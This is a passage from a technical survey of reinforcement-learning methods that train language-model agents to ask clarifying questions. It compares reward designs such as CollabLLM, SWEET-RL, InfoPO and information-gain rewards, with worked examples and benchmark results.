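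For each search question, a model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulator then writes each user's reply to each clarifying question, and a second model answers that user. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. The direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer.

In an invented example, three users ask who won the World Cup in 2019. One means women's football, one men's rugby and one men's cricket. Answering "the United States" is right only for the football user, so it scores 1/3. Asking "Men's or women's?" doesn't separate rugby from cricket, so it scores at most 2/3. Asking "Which sport?" can score 1, but it scores only 1/3 if the second model can answer correctly only about football. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question wins only if the user's reply to it improves the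 result for at least one user. The researchers then train with DPO on pairs of responses, preferring the one with the higher score.

The table gives results on 1,960 test questions. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the system's answers match the set of answers the users expected.

| How the model learned to respond | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
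| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO with scores from simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply scores came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. They helped one model, made little difference to another and slightly hurt the third, while scores based on simulated outcomes improved all three by 5 to 7 points. This supports the argument that raters cannot judge a question without seeing what follows it. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because the outcome scores use the correct answers, which the reward model lacks.

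Asking also helped on questions with only one correct answer, where Llama 3 improved from 31.2 to 42.9. One reason may be that the simulator's replies are based on the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it outright, but a reply can still hint at it, which a real user who does not know the answer could not do.

The method was much less successful at teaching the model when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it asked a clarifying question 56 percent of the time and reached an F1 score of 24.3. Choosing at random, in the same proportion, scored 23.4. The model's choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, against 52.1 percent for random choices. A separate classifier agreed with the labels more often (59.0 percent) but led to a slightly lower F1 score of 23.9. Asking about an ambiguous question doesn't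 help if the model cannot answer it afterwards, so agreement with the labels is an imperfect target.

### Sampling how the conversation continues

Zhang and colleagues look ahead by one reply and one short answer. Writing a document or a program takes longer, and the benefit of a question may appear several turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by simulating what happens after it. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the agent's next message and *f* a possible continuation, the message's reward is

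$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f)\big]$$

which is the average score *R*\* of the conversations that could follow. The score has three parts:

$$R^* = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge score}$$

The task score measures the final product, for example by running tests on a program. The middle term penalizes length, and an LLM judge rates how engaging the conversation was. Wu and colleagues estimate the average from three sampled continuations of up to two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user.

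The cost falls on text, so a short question is cheaper than a long draft that misses the point. For programming and mathematics, λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.5. Once a conversation passes 2,000 tokens, further length is free. Here is an invented case with two possible replies to a programming request:

| Reply | Task scores in three continuations | Tokens | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
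| Writes the program at once | 0, 1, 0 | 1,200 | 0.3 | 0.33 − 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.03 |
| Asks about a missing detail | 1, 1, 0 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.67 − 0.50 + 0.60 = 0.77 |

The question scores about 0.73 higher, and 0.30 of that comes from the judge. CollabLLM therefore rewards more than the outcome. The published rubric for engagement gives its top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a question can raise the reward even if it doesn't improve the program.

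One of the paper's examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks which word-splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge that rates the helpfulness of a single reply rates the program higher. Both replies score zero on the task alone, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. Once the simulation includes later turns, the question scores much higher.

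Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model and with the same model under a prompt to ask questions:

| Model | Document similarity (BLEU, 0 to 100) | Programs passing tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5 percent over the best baseline. The absolute gains over the prompted model are 1.8 to 4.0 points. The trained model also wrote less, for example 2,370 tokens per mathematics conversation instead of 2,900.

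A version trained only on programming also asked more clarifying questions when answering questions about short stories. Its ask rate rose from 16.3 to 52.8 percent on ambiguous requests and from 9.6 to 27.7 percent on clear ones. The first increase is about twice the second, so training made the model better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones, but it also made the model ask unnecessarily almost three times as often.

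### CollabLLM with real people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Participants first made notes about what they wanted, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the conversation every three exchanges and the document at the end.

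Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants spent 10.4 percent less time. Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9 percent rated their documents 9 to 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3 percent of the original model's users. The prompted model also asked questions, but its users took longer than CollabLLM's, and one complained of getting the same questions "over and over". Training therefore seems to have made the questions better as well as more frequent. However, one CollabLLM user still had to repeat information they had already given.

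This is better evidence than simulated users can provide, but the participants were unusually cooperative. They received $10 per conversation, were instructed to answer the assistant's questions thoughtfully, and could not finish before the eighth exchange. The study provides little evidence about users who would rather have a quick draft than answer a question.

### The same credit for every turn

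CollabLLM scores each message separately, but it has to simulate several continuations for each one. GRPO needs less compute because it runs each conversation only once. However, Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that a redundant question then gets as much credit as a useful one in the same rollout.

Suppose the agent faces the four jackets again and earns 1 for the right one and 0 for a wrong one, with no charge for questions. A group of four rollouts might look like this:

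| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −1 |
| Asks about the colour, then the zip, and names the right jacket | 1 | +1 |
| Asks about the colour, then what the jacket is for, then the zip, and names the right jacket | 1 | +1 |

In the last rollout, the user's reply about what the jacket is for rules nothing out. The chance of a correct guess is 25 percent at the start, 50 percent after the colour question, still 50 percent after the question about the jacket's use, and 100 percent after the zip question. Crediting each question with the increase it produces would give 0.25, 0 and 0.5, but GRPO assigns +1 to each.

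More data can correct this if questions are penalized. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the last rollout gets a reward of 0.7 and the one before it gets 0.8. In a group where every rollout succeeds, the wasted question pulls its rollout below the average, so GRPO discourages it. But 0.1 is small compared with the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, so the policy may need many rollouts to learn not to ask the wasted question.

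### When every rollout fails

Rewarding the outcome can also leave a good question without credit. Suppose an agent has to write a function, and the user hasn't specified how to handle duplicate entries. In one of four rollouts, the agent asks about duplicates, gets a clear reply and then makes an unrelated programming error. In the other three, it guesses wrong. All four rollouts earn 0, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

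If one of the guesses happens to succeed, the result is worse, because training makes the right question less likely. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73, while the rollout with the right question gets −0.58, the same as the wrong guesses. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls rollouts that ask the right question but still fail "honorable failures".

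Early in training, all the rollouts in a group often receive the same reward. If each rollout has a 10 percent chance of success, all five in a group fail 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Kong and colleagues measured how often all five rewards in a group were equal on three sets of tasks. ColBench has programming tasks with a simulated user, UserGym has a mixture of conversational tasks, and τ²-Bench has long customer-service tasks with tools.

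| Model | ColBench | UserGym | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 38.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 42.1% | 81.2% |

A group can also be uniform because every rollout succeeded. But on ColBench and τ²-Bench, the untrained models completed less than a quarter of the tasks, so most of the uniform groups there probably contained only failed rollouts.

Whole-conversation rewards can still work when enough groups contain conversations with different rewards. On ColBench, three methods of this type raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14.0 percent to between 32.7 and 35.2 percent. On τ²-Bench, the same methods changed the success rate in each of the three service areas by between −0.6 and +7.5 points. A likely reason for the weaker results is that too few groups had different rewards, though τ²-Bench also has only 178 tasks and conversations that often exceed 30 turns. Kong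 and colleagues respond by adding a reward for the information each turn brings in.

### A critic that has seen the solution

Another remedy is to keep the outcome as the only source of reward and train a second model, called a critic, to divide the credit among the turns. During training, the critic can use information that the agent never sees. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic the reference solution.

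They also built ColBench to test the idea. In its programming half, the agent receives a short description of a Python function that leaves out details such as how to handle unusual inputs. It can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated user, who has the reference program and answers briefly without writing code. The agent succeeds only if its function passes all ten hidden tests.

The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better result than the other. It assigns every agent message a score *A*, and training minimizes

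$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's message at turn *t*, *o*ₜ is the conversation before it, and *c* is the reference solution. Plus signs mark the better conversation and minus signs the worse one. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, and β sets how sharply the probability changes with that difference. Training therefore raises the total score of the better conversation relative to that of the worse one.

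The labels still cover whole conversations, but comparing many conversations can show which turns are associated with success. Suppose successful and failed conversations both contain a question about the function's name, but only the successful ones contain a question about duplicates. The question about the name doesn't help the critic distinguish success from failure, so the critic can lower its loss only by scoring the question about duplicates higher.

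Once the critic is ready, the agent writes 16 possible messages at each turn. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer messages in the top half to those in the bottom half. A question about duplicates can then earn credit even if the agent would later have made a programming error.

The table shows the share of programming tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed:

| Training method | Success |
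|---|---|
| None, answers without asking | 6.9% |
| None, may ask | 22.4% |
| Imitates successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL matched GPT-4o, a far stronger model at the time. The fifth row isolates the benefit of the hidden information, since using a critic without it gave worse results than using no critic. The critic also has to be trained well before it is useful. With only 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL performed worse than whole-conversation DPO, but it overtook DPO with more data.

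Zhou and colleagues also tried simpler ways to score turns. When they gave an untrained LLM judge the same reference solution, its scores were easily influenced by the length and format of a message. A more conventional critic, which predicted the chance of eventual success, put that chance at 97 percent for a confusingly worded message on the second turn. SWEET-RL's critic gave a higher score to a message establishing that the returned list could contain duplicates, which mattered for that task.

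A critic that is given the hidden solution could reward lucky guesses. If the user wants the black jacket with the zip, for example, the critic could score naming that jacket immediately higher than asking a question. Zhou and colleagues prove that such errors average out over the possible hidden solutions when the critic's scores are used in a standard policy-gradient update, but the proof does not cover the ranking and DPO they use.

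The method also needs a reference solution for every training task. Programming tasks with tests already have one, but another model has to write one for a request like career advice, as GPT-4 did for STaR-GATE.

### Combining rewards from separate turns

Some tasks provide rewards during the conversation, such as each time the agent discovers one of the user's preferences. The trainer must then decide how to combine them. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing so in *UserRL*, using eight simulated environments that included travel planning, guessing what the user is thinking of and uncovering the intent behind a vague request. They trained Qwen3 models on five environments and kept the other three for testing.

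Giving each turn only the reward it earned can leave useful questions without credit. In the guessing game, a question earns 0 and a correct guess earns 1, so two questions followed by a correct guess have rewards of 0, 0 and 1, even though the guess depended on the questions. Qian and colleagues report that training with these raw rewards quickly collapsed.

An alternative is to pass later rewards back to earlier turns, multiplied by a factor γ for each turn back. With γ = 0.9 (a value chosen for illustration), the three turns receive 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The same discount can apply to the score for the whole conversation, which GRPO uses to compare rollouts. A correct guess after two questions then scores 0.81, and after three questions 0.73. A plain sum gives 1 in both cases. Discounting works like a small penalty for each question, because each extra turn delays the reward and so reduces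 it.

| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted later rewards | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Own reward, rescaled to 0.5–1 | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

The figures are averages over all eight environments, where the untrained 4B model scored 0.293. The first and last rows differ only in the discount, which raised both models' scores by about 0.06. Dividing the credit among turns by a fixed formula did no better than giving them equal credit.

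All these models first imitated conversations generated with GPT-4o. Without that stage, gains from reinforcement learning levelled off early. Kong and colleagues also skipped this stage when they ran UserRL's best setting, and found that conversations became shorter from the start of training, often because the agent committed to an action before it had enough information.

Qian and colleagues tested their two best models with real people in the guessing game and a story puzzle. In the guessing game, the 4B model succeeded 61 percent of the time with a simulated user and 78 percent with real people, while the 8B model rose from 56 to 78 percent. The simulator mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people volunteered hints. This shows that the models could use richer replies in games where people enjoyed helping.

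The failure of the turn formulas is consistent with SWEET-RL's results, because the formulas use much less information than SWEET-RL's critic. Passing rewards back gives more credit to the turns shortly before a success, even if the decisive question came earlier. Rescaling gives every turn with no reward the same 0.5, whether it contained an insightful question or an irrelevant one. SWEET-RL's critic can compare the content of a question with the solution.

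## Rewarding each question for the uncertainty it removes

A trainer can also reward each question directly, according to how much the user's reply reduces the agent's uncertainty. A good question then earns credit even if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake, and the trainer doesn't have to train a separate critic. However, the uncertainty is hard to measure when a user could mean almost anything.

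### From guessing games to number games

Some of the earliest rewards of this kind come from picture games, where the possible answers form a short list. In GuessWhat?!, a dataset from 2017, one player secretly picks an object in a photograph and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The first reinforcement learning on this game rewarded only a correct final guess. In 2018, Junjie Zhang and colleagues added rewards for individual questions, giving more reward to a question if its answer raised the probability that a guessing model assigned to the right object. In 2019, Pushkar Shukla and colleagues trained a questioner with a reward based on information gain.

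Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, use a similar game with language models. The agent must find a secret whole number by asking about its properties, such as whether it is even. Each answer rules out some numbers, so the researchers can count exactly how many remain. If there are |*C*ₜ| candidates before a question and |*C*ₜ₊₁| after the answer, the main part of the question's reward is

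$$r_t = \frac{|C_t| - |C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

With the four jackets, the colour question always earns 0.5. The hood question earns 0.75 one time in four and 0.25 otherwise, which averages 0.375. This reward therefore ranks the two questions in the same order as information gain does.

ECHO compares each question's reward with the rewards that other rollouts earned at the same turn. Nath and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary GRPO, using the same rewards but giving every turn their total, so any difference between the two comes from how they assign credit. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8.0 percent of the games before training, 14.7 percent after GRPO and 45.3 percent after ECHO. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model without special training, solved 43.1 percent. New questions that ruled out nothing made up 39.2 percent of turns with GRPO and 18.6 percent with ECHO.

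If each question is rewarded for the fraction of remaining options it eliminates, the total reward depends on how many questions are used to narrow them down. Narrowing four options to one with a single question earns 0.75, while halving them twice earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Using logarithms avoids this problem because the total is 2 bits either way.

### Scoring a known target before and after the reply

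Most requests come without a list of candidates, but during training the researchers know what the simulated user wants. They can write that down and measure how much probability a language model gives to the text, first without the user's reply and then with it.

Let *Y* be the target text, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_L, and let *c* be whatever the scoring model has read so far. The average log-likelihood of the target is

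$$\ell(Y \mid c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(y_j \mid c, y_{<j})$$

If *h* is the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply, the reward for the question is

$$r = \ell(Y \mid h, Q, A) - \ell(Y \mid h)$$

The scoring model only calculates the probability it assigns to each token in the target, which takes much less computing than generating a text.

In the rollout that asked about the jacket's colour, use and zip, the colour and zip questions each double the probability of the right jacket. If we treat the choice of jacket as a single token, each earns log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The question about use earns 0, whereas GRPO gave it the same credit as the others.

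If the model's probabilities are accurate, this reward equals the expected information gain when averaged over users and replies. It also works better than an entropy-based reward in individual conversations. If an agent is 90 percent sure of one jacket and the user says "no, not that one," the agent becomes less certain, so an entropy-based reward would penalize the question. But the probability of the jacket the user wants has risen tenfold, from 1/30 to 1/3, so the reward here is log 10, or 2.30.

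### Scoring the user's goal

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use the user's full goal as the target. They work with τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent reads and changes records through software tools. A second, smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, monitors the agent and, after each tool call, either writes one question for the user or does nothing. Training changes only this smaller model, which also computes the scores.

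In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and use a gift card. The goal text contains the customer's name and postcode, the order number, both pairs of sneakers and the card number. Here are the scores for two possible questions:

| Question | New information in the reply | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still want the grey leather pair in size 10? | None | −3.26 | −3.32 | −0.05 |
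| How do you want to pay? | The card number | −3.26 | −2.62 | +0.65 |

A gain of 0.65 means that the tokens of the goal became, on geometric average, about 1.9 times as likely. Silence earns 0 because nothing changes. The redundant question earns slightly less than silence, so the reward discourages it without a separate penalty for asking.

However, the reward depends on how hard a detail is to guess rather than on how much it matters. Suppose a goal is 50 tokens long. Learning which of two equally likely colours the customer wants adds 0.69/50, or 0.014. Learning a seven-digit card number, at one token per digit, adds 7 × 2.30/50, or 0.32, which is 23 times as much, although the wrong colour would spoil the exchange just as surely as the wrong card number. This is an example of the long-known difference between information gain and value of information.

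Deng and colleagues trained the small model on 2,676 decision points from retail conversations. At each one, the model wrote eight candidate outputs, and a deliberately strict user simulator answered the questions. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then reinforced the candidates with above-average rewards. The test covered 115 new retail tasks and 50 tasks from the airline domain, which was absent from training. The agent doing the tasks was always Qwen3-8B.

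| How the small model learned to ask | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Reward from an LLM judge | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Likelihood after the reply only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The untrained model asked three times as many questions as the trained one but didn't help the agent. Using a judge's ratings of question quality and relevance as the reward worked equally well in retail but hurt performance on the unfamiliar airline tasks.

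These differences are small. The 1.8-point gain in retail is about two tasks, and the 3.0-point gain in the airline domain is one or two. The agent also limits what questions can achieve. Even when the user stated the whole goal at the start, success averaged only 18.0 percent, so most failures had causes other than an incompletely stated goal. In one case the questioner correctly asked whether a $600 limit covered only a cabin upgrade or the total cost, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

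The variant in the fourth row of the table rewards the likelihood after the reply without subtracting the likelihood before it. Its poor result is puzzling, because all eight candidates share the same conversation and therefore the same likelihood before the reply. Subtracting the same number from all eight cannot change which of them are above average. The poor result must come from something else, perhaps the way this variant scored silence, or from chance, so it is weak evidence that the subtraction matters.

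Deng and colleagues' wider test is more convincing. They paired the trained questioner with five different agents, and success improved in both domains for all five. The average rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for an untrained questioner more than four times as large. Another team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), later tested the method in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* and found that it raised average success from 17.40 to 22.85 percent with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

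### Scoring the answer with a frozen model

The carryforward request has a short correct answer, 73,260, and this can serve as the target instead of the goal. Li and colleagues do this in CIGAsk, the method behind the trained model in that example. If *y*\* is the correct answer, *h*ₜ the conversation up to and including the user's reply, and *u*ₜ the reply itself, the information gain is

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \text{ without } u_t)$$

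*P*_ref comes from a copy of the model that training never updates. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. One question can therefore earn at most 0.6, while a perfect answer earns 1.

The second term in CIGAsk leaves out the user's reply but keeps the question, while Deng and colleagues leave out both. The difference matters when a question contains a clue. For example, "Do you mean the 2019 figure?" mentions 2019, which may make 73,260 more likely before the user replies. CIGAsk does not reward that part of the increase, but Deng and colleagues' formula can.

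CIGAsk normalizes the information rewards separately and adds them only to the questions that earned them. This changes the result for the rollout that asked for more context before asking which year. GRPO gave both of its questions an advantage of +0.45. Suppose the two questions about the year in that group each earn an information reward of 0.45, and the request for more context earns 0.02. After normalization these become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The request for more context now has a total of 0.45 − 1.41 = −0.96, while the question about the year in the same rollout has +1.16. Training will make the first less likely and the second more likely. (The full reward also has a bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask.)

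Li and colleagues repeated the training with the current model computing the scores to test whether the scorer has to be frozen. The table gives results on PACIFIC, where F1 is the word-overlap score for answers.

| Scoring model | F1, all requests | F1 after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

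A frozen model gives the same reply the same score throughout training. If the model being trained does the scoring, every update also changes how replies are scored. Suppose the model learns that users usually mean the latest year. It then gives 73,260 a higher probability even without the reply, so the reply raises that probability less, and a question that is still useful earns a smaller reward. The model could also raise its reward without helping anyone, by getting worse at predicting the answer without the reply.

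Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this kind of drift. Their explanation fits the rewards during training, which rose from 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen scorer but only from 0.47 to 0.53 with the current model. But they did not measure the drift, and each result comes from a single training run.

Deng and colleagues also score with the model in training, and their questioner still improved, possibly because their small model never carries out the task, so training may disturb its predictions of the goal less. They report that the likelihood of the goal before the reply fluctuated only mildly during training, while the gap between it and the likelihood after the reply tended to widen, as it would if the questions were getting better. Freezing the scorer is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it is necessary comes from one method on one dataset.

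### Scoring the agent's own next message

Kong and colleagues need no target text. Their method, InfoPO, measures how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. If *o*ₜ is the reply and *y*₁ to *y*_L are the tokens of the agent's actual next message, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

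Here π is the model being trained, and ∅ is the placeholder sentence "No information found." The model scores the same message twice, once with the real reply in the conversation and once with the placeholder.

Suppose the agent asks how its function should handle duplicate entries. The user replies that it should keep them, and the agent writes a program that does. The reply made the agent more likely to write that program, so the agent gets credit for the question, even if the program later fails because of an unrelated error. If the user had no preference, the agent would probably have written much the same program with or without the reply, and it would get almost no credit for asking.

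InfoPO adds this signal to the ordinary outcome reward, with more weight when the outcomes in a group barely differ:

$$\hat{A} = A^{\text{outcome}} + \beta\, g\, A^{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\sigma/T}}$$

The two *A* terms are normalized advantages, σ is the standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards, and β and *T* are settings. When all the outcome rewards in a group are the same, σ is 0 and *g* is 0.5, its highest value. Only information gain then guides training.

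This solves only part of the problem with honorable failures, the rollouts that ask the right question but still fail. On ColBench, the programming benchmark, β is 0.3 and *T* is 0.5. If all four rollouts fail, the information advantage has a weight of 0.15, and the question about duplicates can earn positive credit. But if one of the others succeeds with a lucky guess, σ is 0.43 and the weight falls to 0.09. The rollout with the good question then has an outcome advantage of −0.58. Even a high information advantage of 1.5 for that question adds only 0.13, for a total of −0.45, so training still makes the good question less likely, though by a little less than before.

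Kong and colleagues compared InfoPO with three other reinforcement learning methods that score whole conversations. The table gives success rates, with the best of the three in each case:

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-7B: untrained | Best other method | InfoPO | Qwen3-4B: untrained | Best other method | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench | 14.0% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 36.1% | 43.9% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 14.4% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
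| τ²-Bench, retail | 13.1% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 7.5% | 15.0% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The gains on ColBench are substantial, at more than 7 points for both models. On τ²-Bench they are between 0.6 and 1.9 points. However, the paper's text gives the larger model's airline result as 15.0 percent rather than 16.3, and 15.0 would only equal the best other method. With the larger model, InfoPO led in seven of UserGym's eight environments. The paper's headline gain of 14 to 16 percent comes from averaging scores on different scales, so the separate results are a better guide.

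The gains were smallest on τ²-Bench, which is surprising because more than three quarters of its groups had identical outcomes early in training, and an extra signal should help most in such groups. But the benchmark has few tasks, the tasks are long, and an agent that can't carry out the later steps will fail whatever it asks.

When Kong and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained Qwen3-4B on information gain alone, the model still improved on ColBench, from 15.3 to 28.5 percent, but it scored below the untrained model in all three τ²-Bench domains. In retail, its score dropped from 22.5 to 15.2 percent.

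With both signals, the agents on ColBench and UserGym took more turns early in training and then fewer, while their messages became steadily shorter. On UserGym, the information rewards gradually concentrated in the first few turns, so the agents had learned to clarify first and act afterwards. The extra scoring made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

### What InfoPO's two theorems prove

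The first theorem connects the reward to information theory. It concerns the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next message, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward for a turn equals this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t^{\text{info}}] = I(O_t; A_{t+1} \mid H_t)$$

where *O*ₜ is the reply, *A*ₜ₊₁ the next message and *H*ₜ the conversation before the reply. Suppose a user is equally likely to say "2018" or "2019", and the agent then always gives the figure for that year. Before the reply, each figure has a probability of one half. Afterwards, the right one has a probability of 1. The reward is log 2, or 0.69, which is also the mutual information.

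The proof assumes that the second term in the reward averages the agent's behaviour over every reply the user might have given. In training, the model gets a placeholder in place of the reply. A model that reads "No information found." might apologize or ask again, which it would rarely do after a real reply. Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average reward varied only between 0.193 and 0.220. The choice of placeholder therefore matters little, but the test doesn't show that any of them approximates the average over real replies. The proof also uses the log-likelihood of the whole message, while the training reward divides it by the message's length.

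Even where the theorem applies exactly, a high reward does not guarantee that a question was useful. If an agent asks for the user's favourite animal and mentions that animal in its next message, the reward is high because the reply strongly affected the message. Kong and colleagues checked for this on τ²-Bench by labelling actions after training. Sensible actions changed the next step far more (average score 0.380) than meaningless ones such as repeated or invalid tool calls (0.017), so the reward mostly went to useful actions on that benchmark.

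The second theorem gives a minimum amount of information for success. Suppose the user has one of *M* equally likely intents, the opening request gives no clue which, and the agent must identify it. To succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent needs a total expected information reward of at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

where *h*(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability δ. For four jackets and a success rate of 90 percent, this comes to 1.39 − 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.95. One reply about the colour provides 0.69, so it can't be enough.

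The theorem shows that information is necessary for success, but not that it is sufficient. An agent could gather more than the minimum amount by learning about the user's favourite animal and still choose the wrong jacket. This fits the experiment without outcome rewards, where the agents had a reason to gather information but none to use it well.

### Rewarding confidence instead of a known answer

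A film recommendation rarely has a single right answer, and real users seldom reveal one. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, therefore return to entropy. After each user message, they have the recommender write five separate lists of five films and measure how much the lists agree. If *p*(*r*) is film *r*'s share of all the places on the lists, with higher places counting more, then

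$$H = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r), \qquad \text{reward} = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

If the five lists contain 25 different films and every place counts equally, the entropy is 4.64 bits. If all five lists contain the same five films, it is 2.32 bits. A question that takes the recommender from the first state to the second therefore receives a reward of 2.32. Bai and colleagues also tried comparing the entropy before a message with the entropy at the end of the conversation.

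They used these scores to choose between pairs of recommender messages and trained Llama 3.2 1B on the choices with DPO. For comparison, they labelled the same pairs with a reward modelled on CollabLLM's, which combines a judge's score with a check for the correct film. The table shows how often the trained models recommended the correct film to a simulated user, on two collections of film conversations:

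| Reward | INSPIRED | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.5% | 25.4% |
| CollabLLM's | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Entropy, next reply | 27.9% | 31.6% |
| Entropy, whole conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% |

The entropy reward did slightly better, although it never used the correct film. INSPIRED has only 99 test conversations, so the largest gain on it amounts to about one conversation. ReDial has 1,036, so its result is more reliable.

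Entropy measures how certain the recommender is, and it can be low even when the recommender ranks the wrong films highly. If a user mentions a famous thriller in passing, all five lists might fill up with thrillers, and the reward would be high. Conversely, a surprising but helpful reply can raise entropy. If a user says they are tired of superhero films, the recommender may become less certain, and the question that prompted the reply would earn a negative reward. Scoring a known target avoids both problems when one is available.

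### Asking the user or checking the records

An agent can fill many gaps in its knowledge without asking the user. When Li, Zhang and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-Bench, 89.1 percent of the cases concerned facts about the outside world, such as available flights or company policy, and 10.9 percent concerned what the user wanted. A customer who wants a later flight has to explain what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number itself.

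In their system, ProUR, a frozen model first writes five interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, ProUR asks the user. If they agree but the right action is still unclear, it sends a query to a second model that can read but not change the records. Otherwise, the agent acts.

A small model then writes the question or query. The usual reward trains this model, using the user's goal as the target for questions to the user and the next tool call in a reference solution as the target for queries about the world. The reward therefore improves the content of ProUR's questions and queries, but not the choice between them, which the frozen model makes alone.

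With Qwen3-8B as the agent, ProUR completed 28.17 percent of τ-Bench tasks, compared with 25.15 percent for a version that could only question the user. Training the small model that writes the questions made a bigger difference, since ProUR completed 22.51 percent with an untrained version of that model and everything else unchanged.

### What these rewards need during training

All six methods replace the vague idea of a good question with something a computer can measure. Each of them needs something different in return:

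| Method | What it measures | Scoring model | What training requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Candidates ruled out | None, since it counts them | A complete list of candidates |
| Deng and colleagues | Likelihood of the user's goal | Model in training | The goal, written as text |
| CIGAsk | Likelihood of the correct answer | Frozen copy | The correct answer |
| InfoPO | Likelihood of the agent's next message | Model in training | Next messages that reflect the task, and an outcome reward |
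| Bai and colleagues | Agreement between recommendations | The recommender | Recommendations that reflect the user's tastes |
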